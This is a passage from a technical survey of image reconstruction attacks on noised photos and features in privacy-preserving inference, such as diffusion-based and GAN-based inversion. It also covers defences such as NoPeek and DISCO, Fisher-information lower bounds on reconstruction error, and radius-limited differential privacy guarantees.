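Schwethelm, Kaiser and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Privacy Auditing with Diffusion Models*, ran this attack on 5,000 test images each from CIFAR-10, CelebA-HQ (celebrity faces) and ImageNet. They resized the CelebA-HQ and ImageNet images to 256 × 256 pixels and used public diffusion models trained on the same kind of picture.

Schwethelm and colleagues study attacks during training, with the same malicious server as Ziller and colleagues. The server alters the shared model to get a shrunken, noised copy of a client's training photo. It knows the noise level, and Schwethelm and colleagues assume that it also recovers the shrinking factor, which it can find by trying several values and keeping the one that gives the best picture.

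They measure the noise by a signal-to-noise ratio μ, the length of the clipped photo divided by the standard deviation of the noise. They write it as C/σ, which is equivalent when the clipping limit C is 1, as in their worked example. The next table converts μ into noise on an unclipped photo, assuming the average brightness of the CIFAR-10 photo in that example. The ε column assumes the phone scales its noise to the largest distance between any two photos.

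| μ | Noise on a 32 × 32 photo | Noise on a 256 × 256 photo | Whole-image ε | What the attack recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | 0.5 | 4 | 6,600 | A picture close to the original |
| 20 | 1.4 | 11 | 1,000 | Often the class, colours or gender, with different details |
| 5 | 5.4 | 44 | 94 | An unrelated picture |

At μ = 5 and below, the reconstructions resemble the originals no more than two random test photos resemble each other. In the large photos, with noise 11 times the range of a pixel, nobody could see a face, but the model still recovers broad attributes because thousands of pixels carry evidence about each one.

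Estimating the noise level from the noisy image, instead of knowing it in advance, reduces the attack's success only slightly. The learned prior matters much more. Two classical denoisers, which use general properties of images but no training data, did far worse at every noise level.

Schwethelm and colleagues also tested attackers whose prior didn't match the target images. They used a model trained on CIFAR-10 to attack the similar CIFAR-100, and a model trained on ImageNet to attack celebrity faces and chest X-rays. The more the target images differed from the training images, the less noise it took to make the reconstructions useless. With little noise, even the X-rays could be reconstructed reasonably well. A mismatched prior therefore gives some protection at moderate noise levels, but a designer can't count on it, because the operator of a medical service is likely to have medical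 images.

The results fall between two theoretical limits. The attack does better than the raw noisy image, whose error Ziller and colleagues calculated, and the gap widens for larger photos. It does worse than an attacker who picks the true photo from 256 candidates. This worst case underlies the practical version of reconstruction robustness, and Schwethelm and colleagues call it overly pessimistic. But at μ = 5, where the diffusion attack recovers nothing, the worst-case bound still allows an attacker with 256 candidates to pick the right one 99% of the time.

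Most of this carries over to photos that a phone noises before classification, because the server receives the same kind of message, without having to tamper with a model. The ε values don't carry over. Differential privacy in training usually hides whether a photo was present at all, and choosing photos at random for each training step can lower ε. At inference, the guarantee covers replacing one photo with any other, and there is no random choice of photos to lower ε.

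The model learned to remove Gaussian noise, but using Laplace noise instead seems to make little difference. Flamich and colleagues replaced the Gaussian noise in a diffusion model's steps with Laplace noise of the same variance, and a classifier trained on the results was hardly any less accurate. In the example above, Laplace noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 would have an ε of about 8.5 per pixel, well within the range of 1 to 256 that they tested. The randomised bit flips of LDP-Slicing are less like Gaussian noise, so an attacker would probably have to train a model on them.

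### Attacks on features

When the phone sends features, the attacker can't start the diffusion model at a matching step, because the message isn't a picture. *DRAG* (Lei, Chen and Chen, 2025) starts from pure noise and uses the features as a guide. At each step, the attack estimates the clean image, runs the estimate through its own copy of the phone's layers, and measures how far the resulting features are from the received ones. It then adjusts the picture slightly to reduce the mismatch. The diffusion model keeps the picture realistic while these adjustments move it towards the original.

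DRAG runs Stable Diffusion 1.5, a public image generator, for 250 steps with 16 rounds of correction at each, which takes about 33 minutes. Its main target is a 12-layer version of CLIP, a widely used image encoder with public weights. The table gives LPIPS scores, where lower means closer to the original, on 30 photos from three collections. The phone added no noise.

| Split after layer | 2019 attack | LM | GLASS | DRAG | DRAG with a bedroom model |
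|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 6 | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| 9 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| 12 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.19 | 0.49 |

LM uses an untrained network as its prior, and GLASS searches the inputs of a GAN, an older type of image generator. DRAG's advantage appears in the deep layers, where the features contain less information about individual pixels and the attack has to get the rest from its prior.

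The last column shows how much of this comes from the right prior. Lei and colleagues replaced Stable Diffusion with a model trained only on photos of bedrooms. They present the result as evidence of robustness because the attack still came first at layer 12 and second at most other layers. But its LPIPS score at layer 12 rose from 0.19 to 0.49, and its multi-scale SSIM, a measure of structural similarity, was 0.40, against 0.39 for the 2019 attack. At layers 6 and 9 it did worse than LM, which used no training images.

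At layer 12, an inverse network trained to minimise squared error scored better than DRAG on structure (0.74 against 0.67) but worse on LPIPS (0.36 against 0.19, where lower is better). The network approximates an average of the plausible images, so it gets the layout right but blurs it. DRAG produces a single sample, with convincing textures that are sometimes in the wrong place.

Qiu and colleagues' GAN-based attack, mentioned in the section on Arden, makes changes deeper inside the generator than GLASS does. It first searches for an input to StyleGAN2, a face generator, that reproduces the received features. It then adjusts values inside the generator block by block, from the blocks that control the overall face to those that control fine detail, and limits each adjustment to keep the face realistic. On 64 × 64 faces from a ResNet-18 classifier, the reconstructions had a PSNR of 33.1,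 27.4 and 21.8 decibels at three successively deeper split points, compared with 24.1, 21.3 and 14.1 for the 2019 attack. With a generator trained on a different collection of faces, the PSNR fell to 31.9, 24.9 and 18.9.

Both papers also attack defended features:

- NoPeek trains the phone's layers so that the features depend less on the input, by a statistical measure called distance correlation.
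- DISCO trains a small module that deletes the feature channels most useful for reconstruction.
- The Siamese defence, which only Qiu and colleagues test, trains the phone's layers to produce features that are hard to invert.

None of these defences adds noise, so none has an ε. On CLIP at layer 12, NoPeek raised DRAG's LPIPS score from 0.19 to 0.38. DISCO, set to delete half the channels, raised it to 0.74, but the deleted channels were easy to spot because their values were small. When Lei and colleagues excluded them from the attack, the score fell to 0.38. On DINOv2, another public encoder, the adjusted attack scored about the same against DISCO as with no defence (0.15 and 0.14). In Qiu and colleagues' tests at the shallowest split, NoPeek cut the PSNR from 33.1 to 22.4, while DISCO and the Siamese defence only cut it to 31.2 and 29.1.

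Lei and colleagues also tried shuffling the order of the image patches, which suits classifiers that don't need the order. A small network returned 21% of the patches to their exact positions, and some reconstructions kept key features of the original. Shuffling is random, but like InstaHide it has no finite ε, because the server still sees every patch.

Qiu and colleagues list four defences in their set-up. One adds Laplace noise of scale 1.0 to the features, but they report results only for the other three. They also state no limit on the size of the features, so the noise scale can't be converted into an ε.

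### Few tests on inputs with calibrated noise

Few studies have tested generative attacks on inputs or features with calibrated LDP noise, even in 2025 and 2026. Cao and colleagues ran one of these tests, using a face generator against LDP-Slicing. Earlier LDP methods for images mostly sent short feature lists, so few systems produced noised photos to attack.

*Privacy Blur* (Mahloujifar, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2025) tested DP-Pix, which averages an image over large blocks and adds noise to the averages. With a grid of 4 × 4 blocks and noise of standard deviation 0.04, the paper's reversal attack raised a classifier's accuracy on house numbers only from 21% to 26%, and lowered accuracy on handwritten digits from 28% to 24%. But the attack searches for any image that gives the same output, without using a learned prior or accounting for the noise. A classifier trained directly on the noised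 images correctly identified 81% of the handwritten digits and 49% of the house numbers, so the images still held information that the reversal attack did not recover. The noise was also very small, giving a whole-image ε of about 5,400 for a greyscale digit.

*Latent Information Sharing for Accelerating Federated Learning* (2026) tests an optimisation attack and a trained inverse network on noised features, but not a generative model. With Laplace noise at a stated ε of 0.2, it reports reconstructions with an SSIM of 0.72 to 0.86. If that ε covered the whole image, no attack could do much better than a guess made without seeing the features. The ε must therefore cover something smaller, unless the images were so alike that such a guess would score as high.

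*Enhanced Privacy Leakage from Noise-Perturbed Gradients via Gradient-Guided Conditional Diffusion Models* (2025) uses a diffusion model to reconstruct images from gradients with Gaussian noise added, rather than from noised images. More noise slowed the attack and made the final images worse. Image quality peaked early, then declined as the attack began to fit the noise.

The missing experiment seems technically feasible. *What Your Features Reveal* (2025) trains a generative attack on fewer than 4,096 pairs of images and features, without access to the weights of the model on the phone, and reconstructs each image in a single pass. *Conditioning Source and Velocity* (2026) also needs only such pairs, and it presents inversion partly as a way for people to view an image or run a new vision model on it. An attacker can make similar pairs for an LDP mechanism by adding its noise to public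 photos.

### Telling a recovered detail from an invented one

A diffusion model always returns a picture, even from pure noise, and the attacker can't compare that picture with the original. Schwethelm and colleagues propose that the attacker draw several samples from the same noisy photo and trust the features they share. In their example, five samples agreed on hair colour down to μ = 20 and on gender down to μ = 5. Across all 5,000 photos in each collection, the average similarity among five samples was close to the similarity between reconstruction and original.

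If the model samples correctly, the true photo is one more draw from the same distribution, so the samples should resemble each other as much as they resemble the truth. *FixAnything* (2026), a method for cleaning up rendered views of 3D scenes, reports the same pattern within single images, where pixels that varied more across five runs were less accurate. The quarter of the pixels that varied least had a PSNR of 25.7 decibels, and the quarter that varied most had 14.4.

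The argument fails if the prior is wrong. Five samples from a model of bedrooms may all show a headboard that was not in the original image. Todt and colleagues saw a related problem with faces whose eyes were covered by a black bar. They found that recognition systems did better when comparing barred faces with other barred faces than when using restored ones, and concluded that wrongly reconstructed information is worse than none.

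Checking a reconstructed picture against the message doesn't settle whether its details are real either. *HalluGen* (2025) deliberately produces images with false details that still agree with the measurement. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026) shows that, when a low-resolution picture is enlarged, no method can recover a building's true condition if the difference vanishes when the picture is shrunk. But if removing a group of houses would leave a visible trace in the small picture, any method that agrees with that picture must draw something like houses there, and a viewer can trust that detail.

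Noise hides details gradually. Suppose the 32 × 32 photo with noise of 0.5 may contain a mark of 3 × 3 pixels that changes each colour value there by 0.3. If the mark is equally likely to be there or not, the best possible test correctly tells whether it is there 94% of the time, even if the rest of the photo is known. For a mark of one pixel, this falls to 70%. With noise of 1.4, the result for the larger mark drops to about 71%. If a reconstruction at that noise level shows a sharp mole of that size, the mole comes more from what the diffusion model learned about faces than from the noised image.

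An attacker can get a detail right without the noised image having leaked it. If 90% of the faces in the training collection have dark hair, most samples will show dark hair whatever the phone sends. *Protecting Sensitive Data in Image Synthesis via PAC-Private Adaptation for Diffusion Models* (2026) accounts for this with the reconstruction advantage, which compares an attacker's success after seeing the output with the best success possible beforehand. For a noised photo, the test should compare the attacker's samples with samples that the same model draws without any message. If dark hair appears in 90% of both, the message revealed nothing about the hair.

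## Bounds on reconstruction error from Fisher information

Ziller and colleagues' limits on average error don't apply to an attacker who cleans up the noisy image. Other researchers have proved that no attacker's mean squared error (MSE), averaged over all users, can fall below a certain number. They don't guarantee that the server can't tell inputs apart, because Carlini and colleagues showed that no such guarantee is possible when the messages are useful.

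### Information in the message and in the prior

Suppose the phone computes features from d input values and adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. Fisher information measures how sharply the probability of a message changes when the input changes slightly. For this mechanism it is the d × d matrix

I(x) = JᵀJ/σ²,

where J is the Jacobian, here the table of how much each feature changes with each input value. If the phone simply sends one value plus noise, then J = 1 and the information is 1/σ².

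Under the classical Cramér–Rao bound, an unbiased attacker, whose guesses average out to the true input over many noise draws, has an MSE per value of at least d/Tr(I), where the trace Tr(I) is the sum of the diagonal entries of the matrix I. Guo, Karrer and colleagues (2022) applied the bound to training data in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in Private (Deep) Learning*. Maeng, Kariyappa and colleagues (2022) applied it to split inference in *Measuring and Controlling Split Layer Privacy Leakage Using Fisher Information*. Maeng and colleagues argued that for pixels between 0 and 1, a bound of 1 or more makes the system perfectly private against unbiased attackers.

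Few real attackers are unbiased, and even guessing a uniform mid-grey image gives an MSE well below 1. *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (2026) notes that the bounds Guo, Karrer and colleagues computed for individual training samples all exceed 1, which would make every sample look safe, but that the attack by Balle and colleagues reconstructed some samples with less error than the bound.

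The van Trees inequality removes the assumption by counting what the attacker already knows. For a single input value, let p(x, z) be the joint density of input and message, and let s be the derivative of log p with respect to x. The attacker's guess x̂ depends only on z. If the prior density falls to zero at the edges of its range, integration by parts shows that the average of (x̂ − x)·s is exactly 1, whatever the attacker does. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of (x̂ − x)² multiplied by the average of s² is then at least 1. The average of s² splits into the Fisher information of the message and a matching term for the prior, so

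MSE ≥ 1/(information in the message + information in the prior).

For example, suppose the input values are independent Gaussian draws with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The message contributes Fisher information of 1/0.1² = 100 and the prior contributes 1/0.2² = 25, so the MSE is at least 1/125, or 0.008 per value. The best attack reaches this bound exactly by adding 80% of the received value to 20% of the average input. Using the received value alone gives an MSE of 0.01, and ignoring the message and guessing the average input gives 0.04.

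The same noise on a 28 × 28 image with pixels between 0 and 1 has a whole-image ε of about 40,000, which is too large to give a meaningful privacy guarantee, but Fisher information still gives a lower bound on the reconstruction error. However, an MSE of 0.008 corresponds to a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 21 decibels, and a photo reconstructed that well is easy to recognise.

### The first bound for any attacker

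Maeng, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Bounding the Invertibility of Privacy-Preserving Instance Encoding Using Fisher Information*, extended this to encoders with many inputs and outputs:

MSE ≥ 1/(dFIL + Tr(S)/d).

dFIL (diagonal Fisher information leakage) is Tr(I)/d, the message's information per input value, averaged over inputs. S is the prior's information, the average of s(x)s(x)ᵀ, where s(x) is now the gradient of the logarithm of the prior density. The encoder has to be smooth, so they replaced operations with sharp corners, such as ReLU and max pooling, with smooth ones.

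The new bound was first tested on 784 Gaussian values, which a random linear encoder turned into 10,000 noisy numbers. The error of an unbiased attack matched the Cramér–Rao bound. An attack that used the prior had an error below the Cramér–Rao bound, but never below the new bound.

The prior density of photos is unknown. The theorem also requires this density to be smooth, and it isn't, because real photos fill such a thin part of the space of possible images. Maeng and colleagues therefore added Gaussian noise to each photo and trained a network to estimate S for the smoothed photos. With smoothing noise of 0.25, the bound held on MNIST and CIFAR-10. With 0.01, an attack's reconstruction error fell below the bound, and they suspect that the estimate of S had failed.

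The smoothing also changes what the bound means, because the bound now applies to reconstructing the smoothed photo, random noise included. An attacker who recovered the clean photo perfectly would still have an MSE of 0.25² = 0.0625 against the smoothed photo. If the best possible denoiser restores smoothed photos with an error of m, then Tr(S)/d equals (1 − m/0.0625)/0.0625. With m = 0.003, a plausible figure for small photos, the bound is only about 0.066 even when the message contains no information about the photo. So even at its highest, the bound does not rule out a server that recovers the clean photo with a PSNR of about 25 decibels.

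A designer can still use dFIL to set the noise. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-18, an image classifier, when the phone runs the first part of the network and adds enough noise to reach a target value of 1/dFIL.

| Split point | CIFAR-10, 1/dFIL = 10 | CIFAR-10, 1/dFIL = 100 | CIFAR-100, 1/dFIL = 10 | CIFAR-100, 1/dFIL = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first layer | 74.4% | 58.0% | 44.1% | 30.7% |
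| After block 4 | 91.4% | 84.3% | 59.5% | 41.3% |
| After block 6 | 92.4% | 87.6% | 65.8% | 39.2% |
| No noise | 92.7% | 92.7% | 72.1% | 72.1% |

Much of this accuracy comes from training the network with noise, compressing the features before the upload, and penalising features that are small relative to their sensitivity. Without these steps, the split after block 4 reaches 22.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 1/dFIL = 10. At this setting, the message adds 0.1 per input value to the Fisher information the attacker already has. This doesn't guarantee an MSE of 10, since guessing gives a far lower MSE.

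Maeng and colleagues also tested the method on film reviews with the language model DistilBERT, splitting it after the first block. At 1/dFIL = 0.00001, the attack recovered a sample sentence word for word. At a value of 1, it still recovered "charming" and "often affecting journey", and at 10 it got no word right. The model's accuracy at 10 was 82.8%, compared with 91.0% without noise.

The noise rule that Deng and colleagues use as a baseline for InfoDecom sets σ² to Tr(JᵀJ)/(d · dFIL). The Jacobian J of a neural network differs from photo to photo. If the phone calculates σ from the photo it is about to send, σ depends on that photo, and a server that receives thousands of noisy numbers can estimate σ well. The formula for I(x) treats σ as a constant, so it does not account for this leak. Fixing σ in advance from public photos avoids the problem.

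### The trace of the inverse

Hwang, Li and Maeng (2026), in *Spectrum-Aware Bounds on Invertibility for Privacy-Enhancing Instance Encoding*, start from a matrix form of the van Trees inequality:

MSE ≥ (1/d) · Tr((E[I] + S)⁻¹),

where E[I] is the Fisher information averaged over inputs. The 2023 bound adds up the information in all directions and then inverts the total. The new one inverts the information in each direction separately and then averages the results.

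Suppose there are two directions, with information 1,000 and 1, and no prior. The old bound is 2/1,001, or about 0.002, and the new one is (1/1,000 + 1/1)/2, or about 0.5. The attacker can estimate the first direction precisely from the message but learns almost nothing about the second, so the average error must be large. The old bound is still small because it adds the information across directions, so the high value in the first offsets the low value in the second. The two bounds are equal when all directions carry equal information, and otherwise the new one is higher.

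Correlated pixels cause the same problem in the prior. If two neighbouring pixels each have a standard deviation of 0.2 and their correlation is 0.95, their sum varies much more than their difference, so the prior has information of about 13 along the sum and 500 along the difference. With no message, the old bound gives 0.004. If the pixels are Gaussian, the new one gives 0.04, which is exactly the error of the best guess made without a message.

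**Encoders without noise.** Many defences, such as NoPeek, add no noise, so the Fisher information is infinite and the formula fails. Hwang and colleagues derive a separate bound from the directions that the encoder ignores for every input:

MSE ≥ (1/d) · Tr((UᵀSU)⁻¹),

where the columns of U are perpendicular directions spanning everything the encoder ignores. For 784 independent Gaussian values with a standard deviation of 0.2, an encoder that keeps only 392 directions has a bound of 0.02, half the blind error. The bound is zero if the encoder ignores different directions for different photos. An encoder that blanked out each photo's background would get no credit for it, because the background is in a different place each time.

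In practice, Hwang and colleagues also count a direction as ignored if its strength (its eigenvalue in the average of JᵀJ) is below 0.0001 of the strongest, a step their proof doesn't cover. For a linear encoder, that threshold corresponds to shrinking a direction to a hundredth of the strongest one, which an attacker can reverse if there is no noise. With a threshold of 0.01, their own attacks had lower error than the bound. The bound always held when they used no threshold, but it was very loose.

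**Other measures of similarity.** The same approach works for any measure that compares two images by the squared distance between their features Ψ, as LPIPS does. For an encoder without noise, the bound is

(E‖J_Ψ P‖²)² / E‖ΔΨ + J_Ψ P s‖²,

where P keeps only the ignored directions, J_Ψ is the Jacobian of Ψ, ΔΨ is its curvature along those directions, and s is again the gradient of the log prior. The numerator is large when the encoder throws away what LPIPS is sensitive to. With noise, the bound also includes the directions the encoder keeps, and their contribution shrinks as the noise does.

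Hwang and colleagues estimate S, the prior's term in the bound, from a public diffusion model instead of training their own network. For a photo smoothed with noise of standard deviation σₛ, the gradient s(x) is −n̂/σₛ, where n̂ is the noise that the model predicts. They then check whether S is at least as large, in every direction, as the inverse of the photos' covariance matrix, as it mathematically must be. The diffusion estimate violates this requirement less often and less severely than the 2023 estimate, but still violates it. An S that is too small makes the bound too high, so these errors overstate privacy.

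### How close the attacks come

Hwang and colleagues run tests on Gaussian data, MNIST and CIFAR-10, smoothing the last two with noise of 0.1. With linear encoders, they vary the number of outputs m and add either noise of 0.001 or none. They run up to three attacks. For Gaussian data, a formula gives the best possible reconstruction. For photos, one attack uses gradient descent to search for a probable image that matches the message, with the diffusion model as the prior, and the other uses a trained inverse network.

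On Gaussian data, the best attack's error equals the bound. On photos, the bound always holds and is reasonably tight in most cases. Gradient descent does better when the encoder sends more numbers than the photo has, and the inverse network does better when it sends fewer. This is expected, because the network approximates the average of the possible originals, which has low error, while gradient descent searches for the most probable one. The two results differ most when the message leaves much uncertainty about the original. The 2023 bound is tight only when m is much larger than the number of pixels and there is noise.

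A second test keeps the total Fisher information fixed but spreads it more and more unevenly over the directions. The 2023 bound does not change, because it depends only on the total. The new bound rises with the attackers' error, following it closely on Gaussian data and less closely on photos.

The deep encoders are the first layers of a small network for MNIST and of ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. The bound held for all of them, but it was fairly tight for early splits, especially with random weights, and loose for later splits with trained weights. Hwang and colleagues can't tell whether it is loose because it misses some of the difficulty that depth adds or because their attack is too weak. They used only the gradient descent attack here, because training an inverse network for every encoder would have taken too long. Since the inverse network did better on the harder linear encoders, at least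 part of the gap probably comes from the attack. Each point also averages only 16 images, a small sample for testing a claim about an average.

The LPIPS bound also held everywhere, but it was much looser and barely changed once the encoder sent fewer numbers than the photo contains. A designer therefore can't use it to rank the encoders they would most want to compare.

### The ratio to ceiling

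The size of an MSE bound means little for photos. On MNIST, Hwang and colleagues point out, an attacker can get a fairly low error by drawing any white squiggle on a black background. They therefore compare the bound with its ceiling, the value it would take if the message contained nothing:

ratio to ceiling = ln(ceiling/bound).

A value of zero means the message doesn't lower the bound. In the Gaussian example with noise of 0.1, the ceiling is 0.04 and the bound is 0.008, so the log ratio is ln 5, or about 1.6.

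Reconstructions at ratios below 0.01 showed little of the original on CIFAR-10, but some MNIST digits were still readable at 0.005. Hwang and colleagues explain this by averaging all the training images of each digit. The average 7, 1 or 0 looks much like any particular one, so an attacker who learns only the label (3.3 bits) has a good reconstruction. Any encoder that lets the server classify digits accurately must reveal that much. They conclude that a paper reporting both high accuracy and no reconstruction on MNIST probably used a weak attack, like the autoencoder in Arden's privacy test.

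The ratio is also small because it averages over all directions. If every direction of a 784-pixel image were equally hard to guess, a ratio of 0.005 would be consistent with revealing four directions perfectly and the other 780 not at all. Four exact numbers are enough to encode which digit the image shows, or which of a thousand employees sent the photo.

### What an average error leaves out

Every bound in this family has to average over users, because an attacker who always guesses one particular photo has no error on that photo. But an average can hide very unequal protection. In the Gaussian example, a mechanism that sent the raw input for one user in a hundred, and nothing for the rest, would have an average error of 0.0396, compared with 0.04 for blind guessing.

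The differences are less extreme in practice. Maeng and colleagues found that photos with simple shapes and strong contrast had the highest dFIL and tended to be easier to reconstruct. They suggest that the phone calculate dFIL for each photo and treat those with high values separately, though this decision would itself depend on the photo.

The server can still learn something about the input when the reconstruction error is high. In an appendix experiment, an attack used a diffusion model to reconstruct noised CIFAR-10 photos. At 1/dFIL of about 50, one reconstruction showed a white car on a red background, as in the original, but the car's design was completely different. The pixel error was high, but the reconstruction still revealed the colour of the car.

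### Guarantees within a radius

*Posthoc privacy guarantees for collaborative inference with modified Propose-Test-Release* (Singh, Vepakomma and colleagues, 2023) keeps a guarantee for every individual user but applies the usual (ε, δ) condition only to pairs of inputs at most a distance R apart. The server may learn roughly what the input is, but not which of several similar inputs the user has.

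Calibrating noise for this requires knowing how much the network's output can change near the user's input. The local Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of output change to input change within a neighbourhood. Computing it for a large network is impractical, so Singh and colleagues do it only for a small one, after training:

1. The phone compresses the photo into an embedding of 8 numbers (10 for faces), and R is a distance between embeddings.
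2. A small network, the obfuscator, turns the embedding into features that keep what the task needs.
3. The designer proposes a limit on the Lipschitz constant, equal to the average over training examples plus three standard deviations.
4. The phone calculates how far around its own embedding the limit holds, halves that distance and adds Laplace noise to it. If the result is at most ln(1/δ) · R/ε, it sends nothing.
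5. Otherwise, it sends the features with Laplace noise scaled to the proposed limit.

Step 4 needs noise because a refusal to answer also reveals something about the photo to the server. The test and the release each use ε of the privacy budget, so the theorem gives a total of 2ε, with a failure probability of δ/2. Singh and colleagues set δ to 0.05, which is large. If the proposed limit is wrong for a user's photo, the phone still sends a message with too little noise up to 2.5% of the time.

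The table shows accuracy with their best combination of training methods. R is 0.5 for MNIST, 0.2 for Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and 0.1 for UTKFace (portraits with a binary label). The last row shows accuracy with ordinary LDP noise on the embedding.

| ε | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | UTKFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.4% | 37.1% | 65.0% |
| 2 | 75.1% | 55.4% | 69.0% |
| 5 | 89.1% | 67.8% | 70.0% |
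| 10 | 91.2% | 69.5% | 70.0% |
| No noise | 93% | 78.1% | 73.2% |
| LDP, ε = 5 | 19.3% | 17.1% | 57.6% |

The 51.4% accuracy on MNIST is above the 45.1% ceiling for a whole-input budget of 2, even after allowing for δ, so the guarantee doesn't cover replacing one digit with another, and it isn't meant to. The calculation takes about 2 seconds per digit and 3.5 seconds per face on an ordinary processor, and the time grows exponentially with the size of the embedding. It works only for ReLU networks.

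Singh and colleagues trained a network to reconstruct the images from the noised features. On MNIST at ε = 5, the SSIM of the reconstructions falls from 0.70 at radius R = 0.1 to 0.38 at R = 1. (Their PSNR figures of 59 to 66 decibels are about 48 decibels too high, apparently because they combined a peak of 255 with errors on a scale from 0 to 1.) The SSIM is almost the same at R = 0.1 and ε = 1 (0.558) as at R = 0.2 and ε = 2 (0.553), so the noise evidently depends on the ratio R/ε. A provider could therefore halve the reported ε by halving R, without changing the message.

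The radius R is hard to interpret because it is a distance between embeddings. Singh and colleagues chose it by looking at how far apart the embeddings of similar-looking training images were. Hwang and colleagues object that such distances often have no clear meaning, so the protection must again be assessed empirically. *Inference Privacy* (2024) proposes a related guarantee for inputs at inference, and proves that it still holds after post-processing and that privacy budgets add up under composition.

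*Ball Differential Privacy* (Margaryan and Gupta, 2026) applies a restricted radius to the training records of a published classifier. Unlike distance-based LDP, its definition gives the same ε to every replacement within the radius r and guarantees nothing beyond it. The Gaussian noise used in the paper still gives some protection outside the radius, where the budget grows to about ε · t/r at a distance t > r. The definition also covers only replacements with the same label.

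They set r from the distances between records with the same label. At ε = 2 and δ = 10^-6, with r at the median distance, accuracy on MNIST is 83.6%, compared with 78.4% when the noise covers every possible replacement. On BANKING77, a collection of customers' questions to a bank, accuracy is 63.6%, compared with 27.1%. With r at the 95th percentile, accuracy on BANKING77 falls to 52.2%. For a given ε and δ, their limit on the success of an attacker who must pick the true record from ten candidates is the same for every r, but with a smaller r it applies to candidates that lie closer together.
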